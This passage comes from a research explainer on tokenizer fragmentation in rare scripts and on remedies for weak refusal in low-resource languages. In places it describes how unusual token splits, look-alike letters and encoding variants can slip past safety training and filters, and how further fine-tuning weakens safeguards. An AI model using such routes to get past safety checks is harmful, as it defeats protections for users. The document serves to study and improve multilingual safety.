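Familiarity explains only some of these results. In Chuvash, a Turkic language of Russia, the system scored slightly higher with the Latin look-alikes common online (43.0) than with the correct Cyrillic letters (42.3). But the Greek iota did almost no harm in Chechen, even though it is very rare in Chechen text. One possible reason is that ɛ and ɔ are common vowels, so replacing them changes a large share of the words, while a word with an unusual palochka still has all its other letters.

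### What encoding variants could mean for safety

None of these experiments measured refusal, so their relevance to safety has to be inferred. The closest evidence is a 2025 study by Geh and colleagues, which Altıntaş and colleagues cite. It found that splitting a text into unusual tokens could get it past a model's safety training and two safety filters while preserving its meaning. But those splits were deliberate, so the study doesn't show how often an ordinary writer's spelling would have the same effect.

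A model learns to refuse from examples that are probably almost all in standard spelling. If it can't understand a request written in a rare variant, its reply is more likely to be useless than harmful. The risk is greater when the model understands the variant but doesn't apply what it learned about refusing.

Many companies also use a separate filter to check requests and replies. The main model was trained on a large part of the web, including Zawgyi and Chechen written with a digit 1. A filter is often a smaller model with a narrower training set, so it could miss a harmful request that the main model interprets correctly, or block harmless messages because they differ from its training data. Lists of banned words fail even more easily, because ordinary software treats the composed and decomposed forms of a word as different. Normalizing both the list and the message fixes that problem,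 but it doesn't fix mismatches caused by Zawgyi or look-alike letters.

Refusal rates from existing tests may not apply to what people type. Test requests usually come from translation software or professional translators, who are more likely than ordinary users to use standard spelling. A refusal rate for fully marked Yoruba doesn't measure how a model responds to Yoruba without tone marks.

Korean would suit a direct test, because models have plenty of Korean training text and decomposition changes every syllable. Researchers could give a model that doesn't normalize its input the same harmful and harmless requests in composed form (NFC) and decomposed form (NFD). If it refused fewer of the harmful ones in NFD, either the smaller tokens or their unfamiliarity could be the cause. To separate the two, researchers could train one copy of the model on harmless Korean text in NFD, and a second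 copy on the same text in NFC to check whether the extra training itself weakens refusal. Training on NFD would make decomposed Korean familiar to the first copy without changing its token count. If that copy then refused harmful requests about as often in NFD as in NFC, unfamiliarity was the cause. If it understood the NFD requests but still refused fewer of them, fragmentation would be the likelier explanation.

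## Which tokenizer designs reduce fragmentation?

Normalizing text removes some avoidable tokens, and repairing the splitting pattern helps abugidas a lot. The designs below go further by changing how BPE picks its merges, what it starts from, or whether the model has a vocabulary at all. Several of them narrow the gap between languages with little harm to English. Few work on an existing model, and those that do usually make it somewhat less accurate.

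### Parity-aware BPE

Ordinary BPE merges the most frequent pair in the whole training text, so the largest languages decide most of the merges. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed that one step. Before each merge, their algorithm takes a set of sentences translated into every language and calculates how well the vocabulary so far compresses each version:

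compression rate = number of sentences ÷ number of tokens.

It then picks the language with the lowest rate, finds the most frequent pair in that language's training text, and merges that pair in every language. Only the comparison sentences have to be translations of each other.

Suppose a training text contains the English words "low" nine times and "new" six times, and the words "kibu" three times and "tasi" twice from an invented language. The comparison sentence is "low new" in English and "kibu tasi" in the invented language. Every word starts out split into single letters. The table shows the first four merges under each rule, with the pair's count in brackets, and the length of the comparison sentence in each language (English first).

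| Merge | Ordinary BPE | Tokens | Parity-aware BPE | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 6 and 8 | – | 6 and 8 |
| 1 | l + o (9) | 5 and 8 | k + i (3) | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | lo + w (9) | 4 and 8 | ki + b (3) | 6 and 6 |
| 3 | n + e (6) | 3 and 8 | l + o (9) | 5 and 6 |
| 4 | ne + w (6) | 2 and 8 | kib + u (3) | 5 and 5 |

The two languages tie before the third merge, which here goes to English. Ordinary BPE ends with a premium of 4 for the invented language, and parity-aware BPE with a premium of 1. Parity-aware BPE encodes the training text in 47 tokens instead of 35, because it uses three of its four merges on the rarer language.

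Foroutan and colleagues measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is the average difference in token count between two randomly drawn languages, divided by twice the average count. In the toy example it is 0.3 for ordinary BPE and 0 for the parity-aware version. With real text and vocabularies of about 128,000 entries, they found:

| Training text | Gini, ordinary | Gini, parity-aware | Change in total tokens |
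|---|---|---|---|
| 30 languages, FineWeb 2 | 0.064 | 0.007 | About 0% |
| 30 languages, mC4 | 0.067 | 0.027 | About +1% |
| 60 languages, mC4 | 0.144 | 0.083 | About +5% |

The paper's headline figure, an 89% reduction in inequality, comes from the first row. The last row, which has a 42% reduction, is more relevant to rare scripts because it is the only one that includes Burmese.

One likely reason for the smaller gain is that BPE can't merge across chunk boundaries. Once every chunk in a language is a single token, further merges can't improve its compression, but the algorithm may keep choosing that language because its compression is still the worst. In the 60-language test, only 59% of the parity-aware vocabulary appeared in the evaluation text, compared with 73% for ordinary BPE. Foroutan and colleagues added an optional limit on how often the algorithm may pick the same language within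 its last 100 choices. This raised the share to 70%, but the Gini coefficient rose to 0.101. With the letters-only splitting pattern, this problem would probably appear early in Burmese or Khmer, since their chunks are so short.

A small number of translated sentences can be enough. With 100 sentences per language instead of 997, the Gini coefficient in the first test was 0.014, still far below 0.064. A developer can also set a target rate for each language instead of comparing translations before every merge, but this lowered the coefficient only to 0.040, even though the researchers had calculated their targets from translated text.

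To check whether the parity-aware rule hurts performance, Foroutan and colleagues trained models with three billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and tested them in 22 languages. They used a hybrid tokenizer, in which the ordinary rule picks the first half of the merges and the parity-aware rule picks the second half. The hybrid model scored higher than the ordinary one in 14 languages and lower in six, though most of the differences were within the margin of error. English accuracy went from 43.0% to 44.2%.

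The individual scores don't mean much, since some, including both Bengali ones, were no better than guessing. No model was trained with the fully parity-aware version, which has the lowest inequality, and none of the 22 languages uses Ethiopic, Khmer or Burmese script. Meister and colleagues' Tamil result also suggests that a larger share of the vocabulary can make prediction worse.

### SCRIPT-BPE

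Parity-aware BPE still starts from UTF-8 bytes, so a Khmer letter starts as three tokens and an English letter as one. Land and Arnett's SCRIPT encoding replaces the bytes with two starting tokens for every character: one for its block, such as "Ethiopic letters and marks", and one for its position within that block.

A block combines a Unicode script with one of five broad types (letters and marks, punctuation and symbols, numbers, separators, and other). The largest blocks would need too many position tokens, so Land and Arnett split any block with more than 1,448 characters, the size of the Latin block. Chinese characters fill about 69 of the resulting blocks. The scheme needs 468 block tokens and 1,448 position tokens, compared with 256 tokens for bytes.

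BPE then merges these tokens as usual, except that it may only join a block token to a position token, which completes a character, or join two tokens that each consist of whole characters. In the single-language SCRIPT tokenizers, this restriction eliminated tokens that mixed whole and partial characters and made the tokenized text about 1% shorter. Without it, these tokenizers had an average of 6,048 such tokens, more than byte-level tokenizers had.

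The encoding also gives a simple rule for splitting text into chunks, each a run of characters with the same script and type. Letters and marks count as one type, so vowel signs stay inside their words.

How much does this help? Land and Arnett trained tokenizers with 256,000 merges on one multilingual corpus and counted tokens per character:

| Language | Bytes, GPT-4o pattern | SCRIPT, GPT-4o pattern | SCRIPT, own rule |
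|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2150 | 0.2150 | 0.2179 |
| Hindi | 0.3246 | 0.3245 | 0.3233 |
| Punjabi | 0.4982 | 0.4979 | 0.4962 |
| Thai | 0.3160 | 0.3159 | 0.3362 |
| Chinese | 0.6260 | 0.6259 | 0.6537 |

Bytes and SCRIPT performed almost equally when they used the same splitting pattern. After 256,000 merges, the initial encoding of common characters no longer matters. SCRIPT's own splitting rule does 1.3% worse than GPT-4o's pattern in English and slightly worse in Thai and Chinese.

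The benefit should appear in scripts that get hardly any merges, but Land and Arnett tested none. Khmer text in FLORES is 3.33 times as long as English in bytes and 1.18 times as long in characters, and an English token covers about 4.8 characters. With no Khmer merges at all, the premium would therefore be roughly 16 with bytes (3.33 × 4.8) and roughly 11 with SCRIPT (1.18 × 2 × 4.8). That reduction is useful, but the text would still be badly fragmented. Land and Arnett also trained no language models, so nobody knows whether block tokens help a model learn a rare script.

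### Different vocabulary sizes for different languages

*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* covered 97 languages and found that, with equal amounts of training text and equal vocabulary sizes, Latin-script languages needed more tokens than languages written in Cyrillic or in scripts that few languages use. The usual disadvantage of rare scripts therefore doesn't come from the scripts themselves.

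The researchers then estimated how many vocabulary entries each language would need to reach the same token count. For each language, they trained tokenizers with 8,192 to 262,144 entries, counted the tokens in the FLORES text, and fitted a curve of token count against vocabulary size. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. They chose a target count, used the curves to find the vocabulary size at which each language should reach it, and trained a new tokenizer of that size. With a target of 56,000 tokens, the variance in token count between languages was about 85% lower than when every language had the same vocabulary size.

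Some languages can't reach the same token count at any vocabulary size. English, Georgian and Burmese can all reach 52,000 tokens, but there is no count that German, Telugu and Khmer can all reach. Token counts level off as vocabulary grows because a tokenizer that splits text at spaces needs at least one token per word, however large its vocabulary is.

These were all single-language tokenizers. In a multilingual tokenizer, the languages share one vocabulary, so giving Khmer more tokens leaves fewer for other languages unless the total grows, which brings the drawbacks of a larger vocabulary. The paper suggests building a tokenizer of the right size for each language and combining them. Parity-aware BPE achieves a similar result more directly by repeatedly choosing merges for whichever language is compressed worst so far.

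### Merges across spaces

SuperBPE, a method from the same researchers, lets BPE merge across spaces, so a common phrase like "of the" can become one token. The tokenizer first fills 90% of its vocabulary with ordinary merges, then fills the rest with merges that may cross spaces.

SuperBPE lowered the average token count at all six vocabulary sizes tested. The paper also reports smaller differences between languages at every size, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant at the two largest, about 131,000 and 262,000 entries. The researchers estimate that combining SuperBPE with a separate vocabulary size for each language would allow nearly equal counts at 48,000 to 57,000 tokens. Ordinary BPE came closest to equal counts at 69,000 tokens.

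The benefit of merging across words is doubtful for rare scripts. Languages with many short words, such as Scottish Gaelic, stand to gain the most. Khmer and Burmese don't normally put spaces between words, so their tokenizers can already merge across words. If English text took fewer tokens and Khmer text didn't, the Khmer premium would rise, although Khmer users would be no worse off. The researchers also raise the possibility that longer tokens compress text too much, since a model does a fixed amount of computation per token and would do less for the same text, but they trained no models to test this.

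### Adding words to an existing model

All the designs so far require a new tokenizer, and normally a new model. Adding tokens to a trained model takes less compute. The developer has to choose the tokens and give each one an embedding, because the model was not trained with them.

Mehta and colleagues use the model itself to make both choices. They start from the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, in which a model could often repeat a split word from the activation at the word's last token. If the model can do this for a Burmese word, for example, it has some internal representation of the whole word, so they add the word to the vocabulary.

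The new word's embedding comes from the same activation. For each layer, the researchers fit a rotation that maps the activations of tokens already in the vocabulary as closely as possible to their known embeddings. They then take the new word's activation from the earliest layer that passed the test and apply that layer's rotation to it. Finally, they train only the new embeddings on a small amount of text.

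FragMend tests parts of words as well as whole words, because whole words from a small corpus don't cover much text. It adds two to three times as many tokens as using whole words alone. Short additions can increase fragmentation because common software gives added tokens priority over the old ones. If the old tokenizer splits "development" into deve + lop + ment, adding "elop" can turn it into de + v + elop + ment, which is four tokens instead of three. FragMend therefore skips anything under three characters.

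The table shows results for Qwen3 30B on reading comprehension (percentage correct, where guessing gives 25%) and on sorting sentences by topic (F1 score, out of 100):

| Language | Reading: original | Words added | Words and parts | Topics: original | Words added | Words and parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 80.9 | 72.9 | 70.8 | 85.3 | 81.8 | 81.5 |
| Gujarati | 79.6 | 75.0 | 68.9 | 82.8 | 84.5 | 83.9 |
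| Odia | 81.9 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 78.5 |
| Burmese | 76.0 | 72.8 | 61.6 | 81.9 | 82.6 | 79.6 |
| Amharic | 53.7 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 65.8 |

Adding parts lowered reading scores by another 10 points in Odia and 11 in Burmese, although Mehta and colleagues describe the extra loss as minor. Their description does fit the topic scores, because a model can identify a topic from a few recognisable words but needs most of the words in a passage to answer questions about it.

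The alternatives did worse in these scripts. Continuing BPE on text in the target language saved more tokens but lowered scores by up to 60 points. Averaging the embeddings of a word's old tokens worked best for Latin-script languages, but embeddings from activations did better for most of the non-Latin languages.

The savings are smaller when the model generates text. In translation from English, FragMend reduced output tokens by 13% in Hindi, 11% in Odia and 3% in Amharic. The Odia output could have taken 47% fewer tokens with the new vocabulary than with the old one, but the model often kept using the old tokens.

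### Adding missing characters

*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* tries something more modest. It adds one token for each character that the vocabulary lacks, and does no training at all. The best method on average was also the simplest. If the tokenizer spells ሰ as three bytes, the new embedding is

e(ሰ) = (e(E1) + e(88) + e(B0)) ÷ 3.

Averaging byte embeddings loses the order of the bytes. The Ethiopic characters ሉ (*lu*) and ቈ (*qwa*) consist of the bytes E1 88 89 and E1 89 88, so if the tokenizer splits both into single bytes, they get the same embedding and the model can't distinguish them.

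The researchers tested this on Llama 3.2 1B by comparing its final activations for each sentence before and after the change. Cosine similarity, where 1 means no change, averaged 0.81 over 12 languages. It was 0.98 for traditional Chinese, 0.87 for Hindi, 0.76 for Shan and 0.62 for Amharic. Estimating the embedding from activations after the first layer, where the model has begun to combine the bytes, raised Amharic's similarity to 0.77 but lowered the average to 0.72.

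The paper acknowledges that these similarities are hard to interpret because a high value doesn't guarantee correct answers, and it includes no tests of ordinary tasks. Still, using one token per character would cut Shan's premium from about 15 with Llama 3's tokenizer to about 7, since Shan text has 1.42 times as many characters as English text and an English token covers nearly five characters.

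The new tokens can also cause a problem when the model writes, which the paper calls vote-splitting. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to ሰ as the next character and 40% to a space. If 35 points of the 60 go to the new token and 25 to the old first byte, the space becomes the most likely single token. One solution is to use the new tokens only for reading, but the model then needs as many tokens to write as it did before.

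### Models that read bytes

A model can also read text as bytes instead of using a vocabulary of words and word parts. Google's ByT5, an early example, uses one token per UTF-8 byte, so it can represent any Unicode character, and no language gets more of the vocabulary than another.

Byte models treat all scripts the same way, but sequence lengths still differ because UTF-8 generally uses fewer bytes for English. A byte model's premium is the ratio of a text's bytes to those of its English equivalent, which is 3.64 for Dzongkha (the language of Bhutan). The next table compares this with GPT-4o's tokenizer, using the premiums from *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*. The last column is an estimate that assumes about five bytes per English token.

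| Language | Premium, GPT-4o | Premium, bytes | Length in bytes ÷ length in GPT-4o tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Hindi | 1.59 | 2.55 | 8 |
| Amharic | 5.91 | 1.72 | 1.5 |
| Shan | 8.10 | 3.94 | 2.4 |

Switching to bytes would make Hindi text longer, even relative to English. Amharic text would also get longer, but its premium over English would fall by more than two thirds only because English text would become five times as long.

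Sequences of this length take a lot of compute to process. The Byte Latent Transformer, introduced in 2024, shortens them by grouping bytes into patches. A small model predicts each next byte, and a new patch starts wherever the prediction is uncertain enough. The large model then takes one step per patch, while small networks at either end convert between patches and bytes. If the small model were trained on little Khmer, its predictions would presumably be uncertain more often in Khmer text. The patches would then be shorter, and Khmer would again need more steps than better-represented languages. Foroutan and colleagues note that nobody has studied how evenly such models treat languages.

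Two other designs are meant to equalise lengths directly. MYTE replaces common long byte sequences with short codes for meaningful word parts, but it needs a list of those parts for each language. MAGNET uses a separate component for each script to group the bytes. SCRIPT's block and position tokens could serve the same purpose, since they make length depend on characters instead of bytes. The ratio for Shan would then be 1.42.

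### Converting a 27-billion-parameter model to bytes

Until recently, most byte models were trained from scratch or needed patches. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) removed nearly all of the vocabulary from a finished model, Qwen3.8 27B. They kept the 256 single-byte tokens and added room for special markers, which reduced the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384. The bytes already had embeddings, so they didn't need new ones. The model's language part shrank from 26.9 to 24.4 billion parameters.

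At first the converted model handled Chinese poorly, because the original had almost never been given Chinese characters as bytes during training. The researchers retrained it in two stages. The first used dictionary entries and conversations that the original model had written, and the second added Wikipedia. After the first stage, the model could explain Chinese terms in English but got none of 12 English terms right in Chinese. After the second, it got all 12 right. The training took 179 hours on eight H200 processors, which is very little for a model of this size.

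The converted model matched the original within the margin of error on tests of mathematics (MATH-500), programming (HumanEval+) and broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro). It scored four to six points lower on some other tests, including a Chinese exam. On tasks about spelling and the characters in a word, scores rose from 75.2% to 84.0% in English and from 81.6% to 93.9% in Chinese.

The main drawback is lower speed. Each step takes as long as before but produces a third to a fifth as much text, so the model generates Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed. It also takes 6.5 times as long to process a 64-kilobyte prompt. The model can produce invalid UTF-8, so the software has to check its output.

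Zhang and colleagues focused on Chinese and English. Because 45% of Qwen3.8's Amharic tokens were already single bytes, Amharic might need less adjustment than Chinese did, but it also has less to gain. The conversion makes every other language as fragmented as the worst-served ones, and it doesn't change how little Amharic the model was trained on.

The table compares the designs. "After training" means that a developer can apply the design to a finished model.

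| Design | What it evens out | Cost to English | After training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity-aware BPE | Token counts for the same content | Fewer vocabulary entries, so probably more tokens | No |
| SCRIPT-BPE | Starting length of each character | 0% to 1.3% more tokens | No |
| Vocabulary size set per language | Token counts, except where the curves flatten first | More tokens if the total size stays fixed | No |
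| Merges across spaces | Effect of having many short words | None; English gets shorter | No |
| Added words and word parts | Token counts in one chosen language | No extra tokens | Yes, with losses of up to 19 points in reading |
| Added characters | Characters that take several tokens | No extra tokens | Yes, but without tests on ordinary tasks |
| Plain bytes | Access to the vocabulary, but not length | About five times as many tokens | Yes, with retraining |
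| Bytes in patches | Unknown | Depends on patch length | Yes, with retraining |

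## Does changing the tokenizer improve safety, and what works without it?

Nobody seems to have measured refusal before and after a change to the tokenizer alone. Other remedies have made models refuse harmful requests more often in Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala without changing the tokenizer. A better tokenizer therefore isn't necessary for safer behaviour in these languages, though it might still help.

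*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and sorts their methods into better training data, different training objectives and direct changes to a model's internals. It has no category for tokenizer changes.

### The closest test

Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, continued training two chat models on ordinary text in Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu, one language at a time. For each language, one version of each model kept its old vocabulary, and another received 10,000 new tokens for that language before this training. Comparing the two versions nearly isolates the effect of the new tokens.

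The safety tests didn't measure refusal. ToxiGen and ImplicitHate measure how likely a model is to produce benign sentences rather than hateful ones, and TruthfulQA tests whether it falls for common misconceptions. These are the averages over the seven languages (higher is better):

| Test | Model | Original | More training | More training and new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Qwen2.5 7B | 9% | 14% | 20% |
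| ToxiGen | Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 14% | 20% |
| ImplicitHate | Qwen2.5 7B | 9% | 14% | 18% |
| ImplicitHate | Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 15% | 19% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 36% | 53% | 56% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 46% | 22% |

Models with the new tokens did better on both hate-speech tests, but two other things could explain this. Each training run lasted 500 million tokens, so the models with the new, longer tokens probably read more text. The scores also compare the probabilities of written sentences, which can depend on the tokenizer, as with the sycophancy score. The Llama results on TruthfulQA are too erratic to use, since the model without new tokens scored 0% in Amharic and 94% in Sinhala.

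The study also tested how well the models still followed instructions in English. Qwen2.5's score fell from 70% to 37% after continued training alone and to 40% with new tokens added. Llama's fell from 73% to 30% and 34%, respectively. The continued training therefore caused the damage, and the new tokens did not add to it. Whether refusal follows the same pattern is unknown. The researchers have released their adapted models, and if those include the versions without new tokens, someone could test refusal in Amharic, Burmese and Sinhala without training anything.

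Models that companies build for particular languages don't show whether changing the tokenizer improves safety either. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, added 32,000 tokens to an NVIDIA model's vocabulary and cut its tokens per word in eight Indian languages by 38.6%. The finished model scored 86.5% on the IndicSafe benchmark, but they give no score from before the change. Such a score wouldn't isolate the tokenizer's effect anyway, because they started from a base model and trained it further in several stages.

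### How new tokens could help or harm

A better tokenizer could help in three ways. First, it would fit more examples into the same number of training tokens. Amharic text takes 3.48 times as many tokens with Qwen2.5's original vocabulary as with the expanded one, so the expanded one could fit about 3.5 times as many Amharic refusals. I doubt this matters much in practice, because safety training uses little text and is limited more by a shortage of examples. Burmese, for instance, has only 472 human-written examples in Aya, a large multilingual instruction dataset.

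A model could also learn more easily to link a dangerous word to refusal if the word were one token instead of nine. With fewer tokens per word, a model or a moderation filter could read more of a long conversation before reaching its context limit.

The risks come from changing a model after its safety training. A new token usually starts with the average embedding of the pieces it replaces, so it may keep some of their association with refusal. But the model has never refused a request containing that token, and it then learns how to use it from ordinary text, which contains hardly any refusals.

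Further training can itself make a model less safe. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that even harmless training data could weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. In *SafeAnchor* (2026), Llama 2's safety score fell from 91.4 to 24.9 as researchers trained it on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which training on harmless data in new or invented languages also weakened safety.

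Developers can limit the damage that training on a new language does to a model's existing abilities and safety. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo 2 on Amharic, Nepali and three other languages. Ordinary training lowered the 7B model's English chat and instruction scores by an average of 34.1%. Freezing the half of the weights that mattered most for English instructions reduced the loss to 5.9%. The model also kept more of its safety than with any other method they tried, though they measured safety only in English.

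Mistakes in adding tokens can also do harm. When Raj and colleagues added tokens to their model, its score on an English common-sense test fell from 79.0% to 71.5%. It then fell to 34.0% because of a bug, which they later fixed, that let the old embeddings drift by about 4%.

| Possible effect | Tested? |
|---|---|
| More safety examples per training budget | Token savings yes, refusal no |
| Whole words for harmful concepts | No |
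| Longer usable context | Token savings yes, refusal no |
| New tokens have no history of refusal | No |
| Continued training weakens refusal | Yes, but not together with new tokens |

### A gate on the model's activations

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* tests a remedy that changes neither the tokenizer nor the model's weights. The researchers' "few-shot latent gate" tries to correct for the low harmfulness scores of harmful prompts in low-resource languages. It works in four steps:

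1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each of ten high-resource languages, in one middle layer of the model.
2. Describe every prompt by its position along ten axes that together cover those directions. This reduces an activation of several thousand numbers to ten.
3. Train a simple classifier on these ten numbers, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from each high-resource language, plus 32 of each from the target language. The classifier gives each prompt x a score g(x), and the researchers choose a threshold τ.
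4. For a new prompt, change the activation h according to the score:

h becomes h + λv if g(x) > τ, and h − (h · v)v otherwise.

Here v is the harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages together. The first rule pushes a prompt towards refusal, and the second removes its harm signal. The strength λ is the gap between the upper quartile of harmful scores and the lower quartile of harmless scores in the high-resource languages.

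In the earlier example with two-number activations, v was (0.6, 0.8) and the model refused above a score of 5. The first harmful prompt, at (3, 2), scored only 3.4. If the classifier recognises it and λ is 6, the activation becomes (6.6, 6.8), which scores 9.4, and the model refuses. A harmless prompt at (1, 1) moves to (0.16, −0.12), which scores 0.

The researchers compared the gate with CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier methods that also change activations, and gave all three the same data. These are averages over three models and six low-resource languages:

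| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| Gate | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

The gate improved on no intervention by about 20 points. CAST made the models refuse more requests of every kind, so it was no more selective than no intervention. The figure for AdaSteer slightly understates its performance. It averaged 29.4 with its developers' training data, but that is still worse than no intervention.

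The 32 examples per class matter most for Llama 3.1. The gate lowered Llama's average difference from 26.6 to 19.0 without them and raised it to 41.5 with them. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 got most of their gains from the high-resource data alone.

The gate adds at most 2.2% to the time a model takes to answer, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Outsiders can't add it to a closed model, and it might do worse with harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

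### What the gate implies about fragmentation

| Language | Script | Difference without gate | With gate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 20.0 | 40.3 | 20.3 |
| Burmese | Burmese | 34.8 | 53.0 | 18.2 |
| Khmer | Khmer | 44.2 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Sinhala | Sinhala | 42.4 | 62.5 | 20.1 |
| Swahili | Latin | 45.6 | 63.9 | 18.2 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 17.0 | 42.3 | 25.3 |

The models received the same tokens with and without the gate. The gate could help only because the activations already contained information about harm, as the harmfulness scores had suggested, so at least part of the failure must occur after the model has encoded that information. The gains were about as large in Swahili and Yoruba as in the four rare scripts, so the gate doesn't seem to fix a problem specific to fragmented text.

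Fragmentation could still be one reason why harmfulness scores are low in these languages, with the gate making up for the loss. Some harmful requests also get past the models even with the gate. For Gemma, the classifier had missed 93.7% of these requests. For Qwen, the classifier had caught 67.8% of them, but the model failed to refuse even after the push. Better tokenization might help the classifier catch more requests, if it misses them because the model processes the text poorly. It seems less likely to help when the classifier catches a request and the model still doesn't refuse.

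### Training for consistency between languages

In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) change the training instead of the tokenizer. They give the model ordinary safety training in English and add a penalty whenever translations of the same prompt produce different activations. This method requires translating the prompts into the other languages, but not the refusals.

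For each prompt, they take the activation at the last token in each of ten languages, pass it through a small learned projection, scale it to length 1 and put the results side by side in a matrix. The matrix's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, show how many separate directions the activations use. If they all lie along one line, only σ₁ is above zero. The penalty for one prompt is

L = −log [exp(σ₁/τ) ÷ (sum of exp(σⱼ/τ) over all j)],

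where τ is now a fixed setting that controls how sharply the penalty responds. With two languages whose activations have a cosine similarity of c, where c is at least 0, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). At τ = 1, unrelated activations (c = 0) have a penalty of 0.69 and identical ones (c = 1) a penalty of 0.22, using natural logarithms.

The table shows the share of safe answers to a set of safety prompts. "English" means the same safety training without the penalty.

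| Language | Qwen2.5 7B: original | English | With penalty | Gemma 2 9B: original | English | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 95.6% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Bengali | 53.3% | 70.6% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% | 95.6% |
| Swahili | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% | 94.4% | 90.9% | 95.6% |
| Urdu | 33.9% | 50.6% | 92.8% | 93.9% | 92.5% | 97.2% |
| Pashto | 21.1% | 30.0% | 91.1% | 41.1% | 48.7% | 95.0% |
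| Kurdish | 12.2% | 17.2% | 97.2% | 18.9% | 16.6% | 95.0% |

These large gains required no change to the tokenizer. The original Qwen2.5 was also far safer in Bengali than in Swahili, although its tokenizer fragments Bengali heavily and Swahili uses plain Latin letters.

I'd be cautious about the size of these gains, though. Bu and colleagues report no refusal rate for harmless requests, so some of the gain could be over-refusal. Results also differ between benchmarks, possibly because useless replies are counted differently. The original Qwen2.5 gave safe answers to 6% of the Swahili prompts on this benchmark, but its unsafe rate in Swahili on a second benchmark, MultiJail, was 31%.

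Bengali is the only language in the training set with an abugida of its own. Safety also improved in Thai, which wasn't in the training set. Qwen's rate of unsafe answers in Thai on MultiJail fell from 8.3% to 1.0%. Nobody has tried the method in Amharic, Khmer or Burmese.

The method used about 1.8 million training tokens, while *MPO* (2025) used roughly 15 million. MPO instead trains a model to prefer safe answers as strongly in other languages as in its dominant one. It left Qwen at 4.4% in Swahili, but Bu and colleagues applied MPO using their own training data and warn that it may do better with its original data.

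### More safety examples

The most direct remedy is to train on refusals in many languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that this improved safety in 12 European languages, while training only in English wasn't enough. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, went much further and used other models to generate harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages from translated templates. They then tested the trained models in up to 60 languages:

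| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | School maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

Results improved almost as much in languages outside the training set as in those in it. The drop in maths is serious, and Neuwinger and colleagues think it may come from the general instruction data they mixed in. The rise in over-refusal may look worse than it is, because human raters agreed only 65% of the time that a prompt labelled harmless was harmless.

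### Comparing the remedies

No study has compared these remedies on the same languages, so the table can't rank them by effect. The gate has the most direct evidence in rare scripts.

| Remedy | Evidence on refusal or safe answers | Cost | Target-language data |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tokens | None that isolates them | Continued training, which can weaken refusal | A large amount of ordinary text |
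| Few-shot gate | Better selectivity in four rare scripts, in three small models | Up to 2.2% slower; needs access to activations | 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts |
| Consistency training | Large gains in Bengali; over-refusal not reported | About 1.8 million training tokens | Translated prompts, no answers |
| Multilingual safety examples | Large average gains in up to 60 languages | More training; maths scores fell by 7 to 16 points | Prompts and answers, which models can generate |
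| Translation into English first | Removed most of the gap in Swahili and Igbo; untested in rare scripts | An extra step for every request | None, if a good translation system exists |
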